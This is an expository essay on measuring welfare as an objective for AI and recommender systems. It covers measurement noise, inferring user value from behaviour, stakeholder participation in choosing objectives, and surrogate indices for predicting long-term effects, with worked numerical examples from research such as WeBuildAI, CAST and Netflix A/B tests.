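Agreement with another measure is evidence only if that measure is sound. Two scores that treat arrests as crimes will correlate well, and retention will correlate with daily visits for a similar reason. The hospital risk score shows how the other tests can expose a problem. Jacobs and Wallach report that only 18% of the patients one such model selected for extra care were Black, a lower share than racial disparities in health would suggest. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs also differed in health. The model predicted cost, which depends on access to care as well as need.

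### What noise does to the results

*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies this framework to language models that grade text, linking random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. Random error has two effects that matter when choosing a proxy for welfare.

It makes relationships look weaker than they are. Statisticians express reliability as the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.5, half of the variation is noise. Suppose that an early signal, which the company records without error, has a correlation of 0.6 with people's true welfare, and that the company measures welfare with a survey of this reliability. Noise doesn't change how the signal and true welfare vary together, but it doubles the variance of the survey answers. The correlation therefore shrinks by the square root of the reliability:

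observed correlation = 0.6 × √0.5 ≈ 0.42.

If the early signal were equally noisy, the observed correlation would fall to 0.30. Averaging four answers per person, with independent errors, would raise reliability to 0.8 and the correlation to about 0.54. An analyst who doesn't correct for noise may discard a good proxy. She may also prefer a business metric to the survey because server logs record visits almost perfectly, even though this precision isn't evidence that visits matter.

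Noise also makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose a company wants to find out whether a new ranking changes life satisfaction by 0.03 standard deviations, roughly the effect that one experiment with altered feeds found. If the standard deviation of the answers is 2 points on a ten-point scale, this amounts to 0.06 points, as if six people in every hundred had answered one point higher. The number of people needed in each group is

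n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 17,400.

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if the ranking has no effect, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size if it exists (80% power). Because the formula squares the effect, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would require only about 390 people per group.

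A more reliable measure reduces the number of people a study needs. At a reliability of 0.5, an effect that appears as 0.03 standard deviations of the answers is about 0.042 standard deviations of true welfare, and a noise-free measure would detect it with about 8,700 people per group instead of 17,400. These are counts of people who answer, so if one in fifty users replies to a survey, a company that needs 17,400 answers per group must invite about 870,000 people in each.

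Surveying more people doesn't remove systematic error. Repeated readings with a good ruler will average out to a person's true height. Jacobs and Wallach contrast this with the heights people report on dating websites, where both men and women exaggerate but men exaggerate more. With more profiles, the averages would still be too high and the comparison between men and women would still be distorted. Similarly, a survey that unhappy users tend to ignore will overstate welfare however many people answer it.

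### Value as a hidden variable

Surveys reach few users, but everyone who uses a platform leaves a record of behaviour. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, try to infer from that record whether users value what they see. They applied their method to three days of data on Twitter notifications selected by an algorithm, such as a message that several accounts had liked a tweet.

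One approach defines a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if not. Clicks, replies and likes are all noisy signs of V. The system maximises the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did, so engineers don't have to set a weight for each behaviour by hand, as they do in an ordinary ranking formula.

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal what V means, so the method needs an "anchor", a signal whose relation to value the designers are willing to assume. Milli, Belli and Hardt chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. A like would be a worse anchor because people also use likes to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

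An invented example shows how one trusted signal can help interpret the others. Suppose that users value half of all notifications, but none of those on which they press the button. They reply to 6% of all notifications and to 2% of those on which they press the button. If pressing the button and replying are related only through value, the reply rate for all unvalued notifications is also 2%. The rate for valued ones must then be 10% to give an average of 6%. Five out of every six replies therefore go to valued notifications, so the probability that a user values a notification they reply to is about 0.83.

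The same reasoning fails for clicks, because people often open a notification before they decide they want fewer like it. Suppose users click on 10% of all notifications but on 30% of those where they press the button. The reasoning then implies a click rate of −10% for valued notifications, which is impossible. The simplest version of the Twitter model had this problem and gave a "probability" of −1.19 that a user values a notification after clicking on it.

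The researchers corrected this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. They first added prerequisites, such as having to open a notification before replying to the tweet. This removed most of the negative values, but most behaviours now put the probability that the user valued the notification below the starting assumption of 0.5. They then added arrows from clicking and opening to the button, since people need to look at something before they judge it.

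| What the user did | Simplest model | With prerequisites | With arrows to the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liked the tweet | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted it | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stayed on it for over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Turned off notifications | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |

In the final model, what one behaviour indicates can also depend on another. A long stay in the app is strong evidence of value if the user entered through the notification (0.91), but weaker evidence if they were already in the app when they clicked on it (0.64). A weighted sum of behaviours can't represent this difference.

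With the arrows from clicking and opening added, the model requires an estimate of how often people click on valued and unvalued notifications. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated this by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. To see how much the first assumption matters, suppose that users click on 7% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones. The assumptions then imply a 65% chance that a user who clicks on a chosen notification values it. If users valued a fifth of the random notifications, the chance would be 75%. The researchers call the approach heuristic, and they warn that an algorithm trained to attract clicks will raise the click rate for reasons unrelated to value.

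The method also depends on four assumptions about the anchor:

1. Users press the button at different rates on valued and unvalued notifications, whatever else they have done. This fails if they press it indiscriminately to clear the screen.
2. Pressing the button doesn't cause any of the other recorded behaviours. This fails if it prompts people to turn off notifications altogether.
3. Once a user has pressed the button, it is equally strong evidence whether or not they opened the notification first. This fails if people who haven't opened it often misjudge it.
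4. Nobody presses the button on something they value. This fails if a user likes the tweets but finds the notifications too frequent.

Among the notifications that users don't value, the ones they mark must also resemble the ones they leave unmarked, apart from differences that the network includes. If people press the button mainly on political tweets, the model will learn how users behave when politics annoys them and may fail to detect boredom. The meaning of a behaviour can also change. When Twitter began to play videos automatically, for example, watching one presumably became weaker evidence of interest. Engineers can then refit the model to new data, provided that the assumptions about the anchor and the network still hold.

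There is little evidence that the model is valid. The researchers checked whether the probabilities had a sensible order, for example whether a like counted for more than a click. But they had added the last arrows after seeing implausible results, so a sensible order afterwards is weak support. The value for turning off notifications is still slightly negative, a sign that the assumptions don't hold exactly. The researchers set such values to zero. They suggest comparing the model's scores with users' answers about what they value, but did not do so.

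Even a successful test would show only that users value single notifications. The woman with the video feed watches clip after clip and has no reason to press "See less often", so a model like this one would rate her evenings as valuable to her. The anchor determines what V means, so a designer who wants regret to count must choose an anchor that records it, such as answering "no" the next morning when asked whether the evening was worth the time. Few people would answer, but the method can still work as long as the people who answer regret their evenings in the same way as those who don't answer.

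## Whose welfare counts and who sets the measure

A company that has decided how to measure welfare must also choose whose welfare to measure. Users deal with an AI system directly, but it can also affect people who never use it, such as the residents of a street that a navigation app fills with traffic. The operators who build and run the system have their own interests, including revenue. The wider public may care about things that no individual's score captures well, such as whether voters can trust the news.

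An objective that serves one of these groups can harm another. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the example of predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will occur so that police can decide where to send officers. Because the software learns from arrest records, heavily policed neighbourhoods appear to have more crime, and police using the next version of the model send even more officers there. The police may find the forecasts useful, but they harm the residents, who have the least power to correct the model. LaCroix expects the most serious failures where the people affected are not the ones who build, deploy, use or profit from the system.

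Zhou, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a reply can satisfy the user and harm someone who isn't present. Asking users for more feedback won't reveal that harm. Zhou, Chen and He argue that designers must decide whose interests count before they optimise anything.

### Three groups and two policies

Suppose a platform could measure the welfare of three equally large groups on a common scale, where 0 means no benefit. Policy A gives the groups 10, 1 and 1, and policy B gives them 4, 4 and 3.

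| Rule for combining the scores | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 12 | 11 | A |
| Multiply them | 10 | 48 | B |
| Take the lowest | 1 | 3 | B |
| Count the groups that prefer the policy | 1 | 2 | B |

The sum doesn't depend on who receives the benefit, so the first group's gain of 6 under policy A outweighs the other groups' losses of 3 and 2. The product favours balance, because raising a group from 1 to 2 counts for as much as raising it from 5 to 10. The minimum depends only on the worst-off group, and a count of groups leaves out how much each one gains or loses. All four rules use the same data, so better measurement can't settle which one the platform should use. That choice is a value judgement about how much inequality to accept for a higher total.

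There is a well-known argument for the sum, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out and then criticise. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences, and those of the system choosing for them, satisfy the usual consistency conditions for choices under uncertainty. He also assumed that people share the same beliefs and that the system prefers any outcome that everyone prefers. It follows that the system must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities:

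U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would become should give each possibility the same probability. In the example, halving the first group's weight gives policy A a score of 7 and policy B a score of 9, so even the sum favours B.

The other rules also involve hidden choices. Adding 30 points to every score doesn't change how the policies rank by sum or by minimum, but it gives policy A the higher product, by 38,440 to 38,148. A team that multiplies scores must therefore justify where it puts zero, which is difficult for something like life satisfaction.

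Some considerations may not belong in such a formula. Zhou and colleagues argue that a reply's helpfulness shouldn't make up for a privacy violation, as it could in a weighted sum. A designer can instead set a constraint, such as a minimum score of 2 for every group, which rules out policy A before any scores are added. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider giving some people a veto. For example, most of a company's users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could reasonably object to letting that majority decide.

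### A food charity whose stakeholders voted

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let stakeholders settle a trade-off of this kind themselves. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit. Shops and other donors report surplus food, a dispatcher chooses a recipient such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of recipients received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but tends to favour wealthier areas, where many donors are. Sending it where the need is greatest may mean longer drives.

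The study began with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one). Fifteen completed all the individual sessions. Nearly all were white, and they had chosen to take part. The people who eat the food did not participate, because they generally knew nothing about how it reached them and the organisation had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests.

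Each participant built a model of their own views on who should receive a donation. The researchers had selected eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the number of weeks since the recipient last received a donation and the poverty rate in the recipient's area. Participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients, and a program found the weights on these factors that best explained their choices. They could then write their own rule by assigning points to each factor. Of the fifteen who finished, ten preferred the learned model and five their own rule.

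The two methods sometimes produced different values from the same person. One staff member's written rule favoured areas with low incomes and high poverty, but the comparisons reminded her of daily operations, and in those she gave more weight to travel time. She chose the learned model because she found it more practical. A man from a recipient organisation chose his written rule, even though it predicted 76% of his answers in a later test and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. People may therefore not endorse a model that predicts their choices well.

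For each donation, each participant's model then ranked all the eligible recipients on that participant's behalf, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. With three options, this rule gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. If one model ranks them a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then a gets 2 points, b gets 3 and c gets 1, so b wins. The system showed the top twelve recipients to a dispatcher, who made the final decision.

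All but one of the participants asked thought that a group's voting power should depend on its role. On average they gave 46% to the organisation's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They gave the most to staff, who already ran the service, because staff knew the whole operation. Members of each group shared its votes equally, so each staff member had about 15 votes in every 100 and each recipient organisation had about 3.

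*WeBuildAI* compares the resulting algorithm with the dispatchers' decisions on 1,760 donations from 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Stakeholders' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index: 0 if all receive the same, 100 if one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
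| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on both sides of the trade-off, which suggests that the dispatchers had been sacrificing equity without gaining efficiency. But this was a simulation on past data, in which the algorithm had to respect opening hours and the types of food a recipient accepted but never had to find a driver. The comparison also can't show that participation caused the improvement, because the study didn't test an algorithm with weights set by the researchers, which might have done equally well. The study also didn't measure whether the people who received the food were better off.

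The evidence that participation changed what people knew and thought is more direct. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and one staff member began to doubt her emphasis on travel time. Participants said being included made them trust the algorithm and the organisation more, although one volunteer, who considered the algorithm fair, trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

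Voting has limits even when it works as intended. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) uses a school assignment algorithm to argue that combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic governance. In Pittsburgh, participants could decide how much each factor mattered, but the researchers had selected the factors and proposed the voting rule. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) adds that voting can lead to bad outcomes when participants have very unequal power. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a Borda vote for AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute, but the researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

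### What experts and stakeholders each know

The best argument for giving experts authority over an objective is that they can discover causes that stakeholders can't see. For example, a worse ranking on Bing caused a small drop in active days that no individual user could have noticed and that took a very large experiment to detect. People who vote without this kind of information may choose a measure that defeats their own aims. Consultation also takes time, and *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when people are consulted repeatedly and see no results.

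The argument for letting stakeholders set the measure is that experts bring their own values and may not notice. Lee and colleagues cite software meant to set fairer school start times in Boston. Its designers tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to families, and the city dropped the plan after residents objected. Stakeholders also have knowledge that experts lack. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people exposed to a harm tend to know more about it, and that if most annotators don't recognise an antisemitic trope, averaging their judgements will teach a chatbot that the trope is harmless. Giving more weight to the people the trope targets would make the labels more accurate as well as fairer.

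These arguments concern different kinds of knowledge, which suggests that stakeholders could decide which outcomes matter and what trade-offs are acceptable, while experts estimate each option's effects. In the food example, stakeholders would decide how many extra miles are worth driving to reach a poorer area, and analysts would calculate how many miles each policy requires.

Technical decisions often contain value judgements. The researchers in Pittsburgh kept only factors with reliable data, which was technically sensible but excluded any need nobody had recorded. The choice between pairwise comparisons and written rules also affected how much weight one participant gave to poverty. Stakeholders who set the goals but can't question such decisions have less control than they appear to.

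### The charge of paternalism

Any objective based on people's long-term welfare can be criticised as paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. Suppose a woman who watches a video feed for two hours every evening asks for another clip, but the feed has stopped offering them to her because its designers think she would be better off reading. The designers have substituted their judgement for hers. Letting stakeholders set the objective doesn't remove the problem, because a majority of them can be paternalistic too.

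One reply is to make the objective opt-in, so that it applies only to people who have asked for it. This works well if the woman turns on a two-hour limit in the morning and is glad of it at night. But if she can turn it off instantly, it won't restrain the impulse it was meant to restrain. A delay before the change takes effect would hold her to her own earlier decision, which is easier to defend than holding her to the designers' decision. Opting in protects only users, though, and the residents of a congested street can't opt out of the effects of someone else's navigation app.

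Another reply is that the system should aim at what people would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. It handles cases where someone changes their mind after learning a fact, but not cases where their values change. For example, preferences can adapt to an addictive or oppressive environment without the person becoming better informed. The approach is also risky in practice, because designers who are free to guess what someone would want under ideal conditions can justify almost anything. It would be safer to give the woman the relevant information, such as how long she watched last week and how she later rated those evenings, and let her decide.

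Defenders of a welfare objective can also promise to revise it, so that people can challenge it after seeing its effects. This makes mistakes less permanent, but people can challenge only what they know about. An engagement objective is no more neutral, because somebody chose it for users too. The charge of paternalism is therefore strong when a welfare objective overrides a considered request, but much weaker when it replaces a metric no user asked for.

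### Standards and values instead of preferences

Both opt-in and informed choice aim to satisfy a person's preferences, suitably improved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target, because people construct them from their values and reasons, and because preferences vary with the situation and with what other people think. If someone's preferences conflict from one day to the next, a system needs a further standard to determine which ones to follow.

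Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already use such standards without describing them that way. Annotators in RLHF usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than say what they would want for themselves. The paper also cites a proof that RLHF with many annotators is equivalent to a Borda count, so the annotators are in effect voting, much as the stakeholders in Pittsburgh did.

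Their alternative is to align each system with standards suited to its social role. Everyone affected should negotiate those standards. A good assistant, for example, would admit uncertainty about what a person wants. It would help with a hard choice without pretending to know the best answer, allow the person's values to develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. Self-driving cars would have different standards, such as the rules of the road. People who can't agree on how to rank every possible outcome may still agree on standards like these.

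If stakeholders don't agree on standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the standards that people would hypothetically accept, or letting each party run its own system where the effects on others are small. The first option gives power back to whoever decides what people would accept. Separate systems don't help with predictive policing, where the problem is the effects on others. Standards also mainly limit what a system may do, so a social media feed would still need an objective for ranking the posts they allow.

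*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply a better description of what people care about. (The two papers share two authors, so they aren't fully independent support for each other.) A preference ordering records that someone chose A over B but not why, so it can't distinguish compulsive scrolling from a wish to keep in touch with friends. More information is lost as it moves up through an organisation, where the wish for connection is reduced to engagement, then to daily active users, then to quarterly revenue. Written principles keep more of the meaning, but they can be vague enough for a slogan to pass as a value.

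Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which would represent values together with the reasons behind them. Such models should distinguish lasting values from addictions and passing fads, represent values that people hold collectively, and apply to new situations. An assistant using one might learn that a user who asks about health wants "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life.

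The paper claims that this doesn't impose any particular view of a good life, just as grammar restricts how people form sentences but not what they say. The comparison is only partly convincing, because classifying someone's evening habit as an addiction already involves a judgment about how that person should live. The paper appeals to what most people would recognise as a value, which gives little protection to people with unusual values. It also acknowledges that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

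### Objectives as a matter of governance

LaCroix sees disputes like these as a reason to treat the choice of objective as a continuing problem of governance. He identifies three ways a system can fail the people it is supposed to serve. Its objective may be a poor proxy for the real goal, the people concerned may lack the information to check what it does, or the system may serve some people's goals at the expense of others'. Fixing one problem can worsen another, since including more people usually makes it harder to agree on a precise objective. He therefore asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

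Each kind of failure calls for different institutions. Regulators and liability law can restrict which objectives companies pursue. Audits and compulsory incident reports can give outsiders missing information, and public consultation or formal representation can change whose interests count. The food-donation project represented stakeholders well, but it left out the people who ate the food. It also gave dispatchers useful information by showing how each group ranked a recipient. It did much less to test the objective, because nobody checked whether the eight factors reflected what the recipients' clients needed.

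LaCroix uses the same distinctions to criticise the view that a fair procedure is enough. People can agree on how to choose an objective and still end up with a bad proxy, or with a system that none of them can inspect. Participants with more expertise or money also tend to have more influence over the procedure, even when its rules are fair.

LaCroix goes further and claims that nobody can measure how misaligned a system is when its goal is complex enough. He argues that if we had a reliable measure of the gap between the proxy and the goal, we could use it to build a better proxy. But a measure can be too slow or expensive to train a system on and still be good enough to check one. A company can't wait six months for a survey before ranking each post, but it can use the survey to find out whether its ranking helped. His objection is more persuasive where people disagree about what the survey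 should ask.

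## Predicting a long-term outcome from early signals

A company that must decide this month whether to keep a new ranking can use what its users do in the first week to predict how they will feel next year. The users' first-week behavior is then a surrogate, meaning a proxy used to predict an action's effect on a later outcome.

Predicting how an action will affect a long-term outcome is harder than predicting the outcome itself, because an action can change an early signal without changing the outcome. For example, grey hair predicts how many years someone has left to live, but dyeing it doesn't lengthen their life.

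### Surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers have long relied on surrogates because the outcome they care about is often survival. It may take years to learn whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so researchers often measure tumour size instead.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that relying on an early signal can go badly wrong. After a heart attack, people who often have irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, expecting them to save lives. The trial's investigators first gave patients the drugs briefly to find those whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned 1,498 such patients to take either a drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo. In 1991, they reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had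 died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when an action improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion for a valid surrogate. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing their treatment must not improve our prediction of the outcome. Irregular heartbeats fail this test because a patient who takes flecainide is at greater risk than one who has equally few irregular beats but doesn't take it.

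### The surrogate index

A single measurement rarely captures the whole effect of a treatment. Smaller classes, for example, may raise children's later earnings partly through skills that standardised tests don't record. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines several early measurements into one prediction of the later outcome, called a surrogate index.

The method needs two datasets. A short experiment records each person's treatment T, background characteristics X and early measurements S, but ends before anyone can observe the outcome Y. A historical dataset records X, S and Y for other people, but not whether they had the treatment. The analyst then takes three steps:

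1. In the historical data, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the early measurements and background: μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].
2. Use the model to predict the outcome of each person in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treated group.

In the simplest case, the model is a weighted sum. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the historical data, each extra point in maths goes with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the share of pupils who finish school, and each extra point in reading goes with a rise of 1 percentage point. The predicted effect of smaller classes on that share is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points. The weights come from data instead of someone's opinion about whether maths matters more than reading.

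The prediction equals the true effect under three assumptions. Below, ⊥ means "is independent of", and Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes a person would have with and without the treatment.

1. Unconfounded treatment: T ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X in the experiment. Among people with the same background, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with it or without it. Random assignment guarantees this.
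2. Surrogacy: T ⊥ Y | S, X in the experiment. This is Prentice's criterion, applied to all the early measurements together. Usually it means that the treatment affects the outcome only through those measurements.
3. Comparability: the distribution of Y given S and X is the same in the experiment as in the historical data.

For either group t in the experiment, the average outcome is then

E[Y | T = t] = E[ E[Y | S, X, T = t] | T = t ]

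= E[ E[Y | S, X] | T = t ] (by surrogacy)

= E[ μ(S, X) | T = t ] (by comparability).

The first equality always holds because it only averages outcomes among people with the same S and X, then averages across those groups. Surrogacy lets the analyst drop the treatment from the inner prediction, and comparability lets the analyst use the prediction from the historical data in its place. Because the experimenters assigned the treatment at random, the difference between the two groups' averages is the treatment's effect. If the assignment was random only among people with the same X, the analyst must also adjust for X.

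Athey and colleagues point out that these two datasets alone are not enough to test surrogacy, because neither records both the treatment and the later outcome for the same person.

### A tutoring tool that supplies the answers

A school wants to know whether a tutoring tool helps students pass an exam at the end of the year. After a month, it can see only whether they have finished a set of practice questions. In past years, 80% of the students who finished the set passed the exam, compared with 50% of the others. In a randomised experiment, the tool raises the share who finish from 40% to 60%.

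Without the tool, the expected pass rate is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%. With it, the index predicts 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%, a gain of 6 percentage points. But suppose the tool raises completion by supplying the answers, so that students who finish with its help learn less and only 60% of them pass. The true pass rate is then 56%, a loss of 6 points.

| | Finish the set | Pass, if they finish | Pass, if they don't | Pass overall |
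|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 40% | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| With the tool, as the index predicts | 60% | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| With the tool, if it supplies the answers | 60% | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| With the tool, if finishing is only a sign of diligence | 60% | 70% | 50% | 62% |

Surrogacy fails when the tool supplies the answers, because a student who finished the set with the tool is less likely to pass than one who finished without it. The school couldn't learn this from more past data, because no student had the tool then. Adding a short quiz taken without the tool might make a better surrogate. Students who had copied the answers would do badly on the quiz, so an index that included the quiz score could predict the lower pass rate.

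The last row of the table shows what happens if the practice questions teach nothing. Diligent students finish the set, and 80% of them would have passed without it. The tool leads some less diligent students to finish, and half of them pass, as they would have without the tool. Completion rises, but the pass rate doesn't change. The index overstates the tool's effect because finishing the set predicts passing but doesn't cause it. Diligence is an unobserved confounder, a hidden cause of both the surrogate and the outcome. Random assignment of the tool doesn't remove it, because nobody assigned students at random to finish the set.

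An unobserved confounder can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change to a subscription service that greatly increases engagement among users who were unlikely to cancel and slightly decreases it among users who were close to cancelling. Average engagement rises, so the index predicts better retention, but more users cancel.

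### Tests against known long-term results

Researchers can test the method on old experiments whose long-term results they already have. They hide those results, calculate the index, and compare its estimate with the measured long-term effect.

Athey and colleagues did this with a job-training programme at several sites in California, with nine years of data on participants. They treated Riverside as the new experiment and hid its long-term outcomes. They used Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the historical data and hid the treatment. An index built from employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters gave estimates close to the programme's long-run effects in Riverside. For employment, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty from chance, was 35% smaller than for the direct estimate. The index is more precise because it leaves out later events that had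 nothing to do with the training.

This is a favourable case, because the historical data came from the same programme in the same state. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog gives a harder one, in which a researcher runs a job-training trial in Guatemala and uses Mexican social security records to estimate the link between early and later employment. Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a "library" of surrogates that have matched long-term results for particular kinds of programme. If six quarters of data predict long-term results for many training programmes, they are more likely to do so for the next one.

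Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested a broader range of treatments using nine randomised trials from Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The trials covered interventions such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and measured outcomes 5 to 20 years later. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever method they used to build it. They attribute this to missing surrogates and to bias in the prediction model. The index's standard errors were on average 52% as large as those from the trials' own long-term results.

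For a measure of welfare, the index's average error could matter more than its precision. With standard errors 52% as large, detecting a change of 0.03 standard deviations in life satisfaction would take about 4,700 people per group instead of 17,400. But an average error of 0.05 is larger than that change, so the index could produce a precise estimate with the wrong sign. Bernard and colleagues suggest reading the estimates as a reasonable lower bound, but this is risky for any single treatment because the index can also overestimate, as it does with the tutoring tool.

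They found no evidence that the index was less biased when its model predicted the outcome more accurately in the historical data. Choosing surrogates only by how well they predict who will do well may therefore do little to help a team estimate the effects of its changes more accurately.

Noise in the early measurements is another reason for underestimates. In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) assume that the treatment works through a hidden state, such as a customer's satisfaction, and that a company sees only noisy signs of it, such as clicks and session lengths. With k equally noisy signs whose errors are independent, the index recovers this share of the true effect:

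k × (variance of the hidden state) / (k × variance of the hidden state + variance of the noise).

If the noise in each sign is as large as the differences in satisfaction, using one sign gives half the true effect, using four gives 80% and using ten gives 91%. Lal and colleagues therefore recommend keeping many signs and limiting the weight on each, instead of selecting the few that correlate best with the outcome. Extra signs help less when they share the same errors. For example, ten measures of time spent in an app all overstate the satisfaction of a user who leaves it open while cooking.

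### Correcting for a hidden cause

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) presents a method that corrects for an unobserved confounder, such as the students' diligence, using two imperfect signs of it. In job training, the confounder might be ability. A test score from before the programme reflects ability, and a later survey of how confident people are about finding work may too.

Adding the test score to the prediction model removes only part of the problem, because the score is a noisy measure of ability. But if the score and the survey answers are related only through ability, the relationship between them indicates how much of the score is noise. Formally, Hung and Chen look in the historical data for a function h that satisfies

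E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X],

where W is the test score and Z the survey answer. This function replaces μ as the index, and the analyst averages it over each group as before.

Both signs must meet strict conditions. Among people of equal ability and background, the test score must be unrelated to the training, the early outcomes and the survey answers. The survey answers may be related to later earnings only through ability, background and the early outcomes.

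Hung and Chen tested the method on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They randomly split the participants of a randomised experiment in half, then hid the fourth-year results for one half and the treatment assignments for the other. Their surrogates were earnings and employment in the second and third years.

| Method | Estimated effect on weekly earnings in year four | Standard error |
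|---|---|---|
| The experiment itself | $15.30 | $5.49 |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 | $3.70 |
| Standard index with the two signs as extra predictors | $7.30 | $3.69 |
| Corrected index | $16.43 | $7.92 |

The standard index captured less than half of the effect. According to Hung and Chen, this is because people in training give up work now to earn more later, so low early earnings can reflect an investment. In the historical data, however, low early earnings mostly indicate low ability, so the index counts time spent in training against the programme.

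The corrected estimate is close to the truth, but its standard error implies a 95% interval from about $1 to $32, which includes the standard index's answer. Hung and Chen's two signs were also less convincing than a test score and a survey. They were whether a person held a high-school equivalency certificate and whether their first language was English. The method assumes that the certificate doesn't itself help someone get a job, but it may. Random splitting also made the two datasets comparable by design, an advantage a company using last year's records wouldn't have.

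The correction still requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogates. It could help when finishing the practice set is a sign of diligence, but not when the tool supplies the answers. If the data include no one whose treatment and exam result are both recorded, no method can recover an effect that bypasses the surrogates.

### Using an index to make decisions

A company may not need an accurate estimate if it only has to decide whether to launch a change. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined how often an index would have led Netflix to the same decision as longer-term data. The 200 tests compared 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. The index used a metric's values from the first 14 days to predict its daily average over 63 days. The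 average included those 14 days, so more than a fifth of the data behind it was already known.

Zhang and colleagues report that the index and the 63-day results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect. A rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have been right that often. (The index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases. The gap between the two shares limits agreement to 92.5%, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

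The figures for launches are more informative. Suppose Netflix launches only versions that are statistically significant improvements. Of the versions it would have launched based on the index, 79% were also significant improvements at 63 days. These launches included 65% of the versions it would have launched based on the 63-day results, and none that were significantly harmful at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed improvements, but that shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to 300% more. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones.

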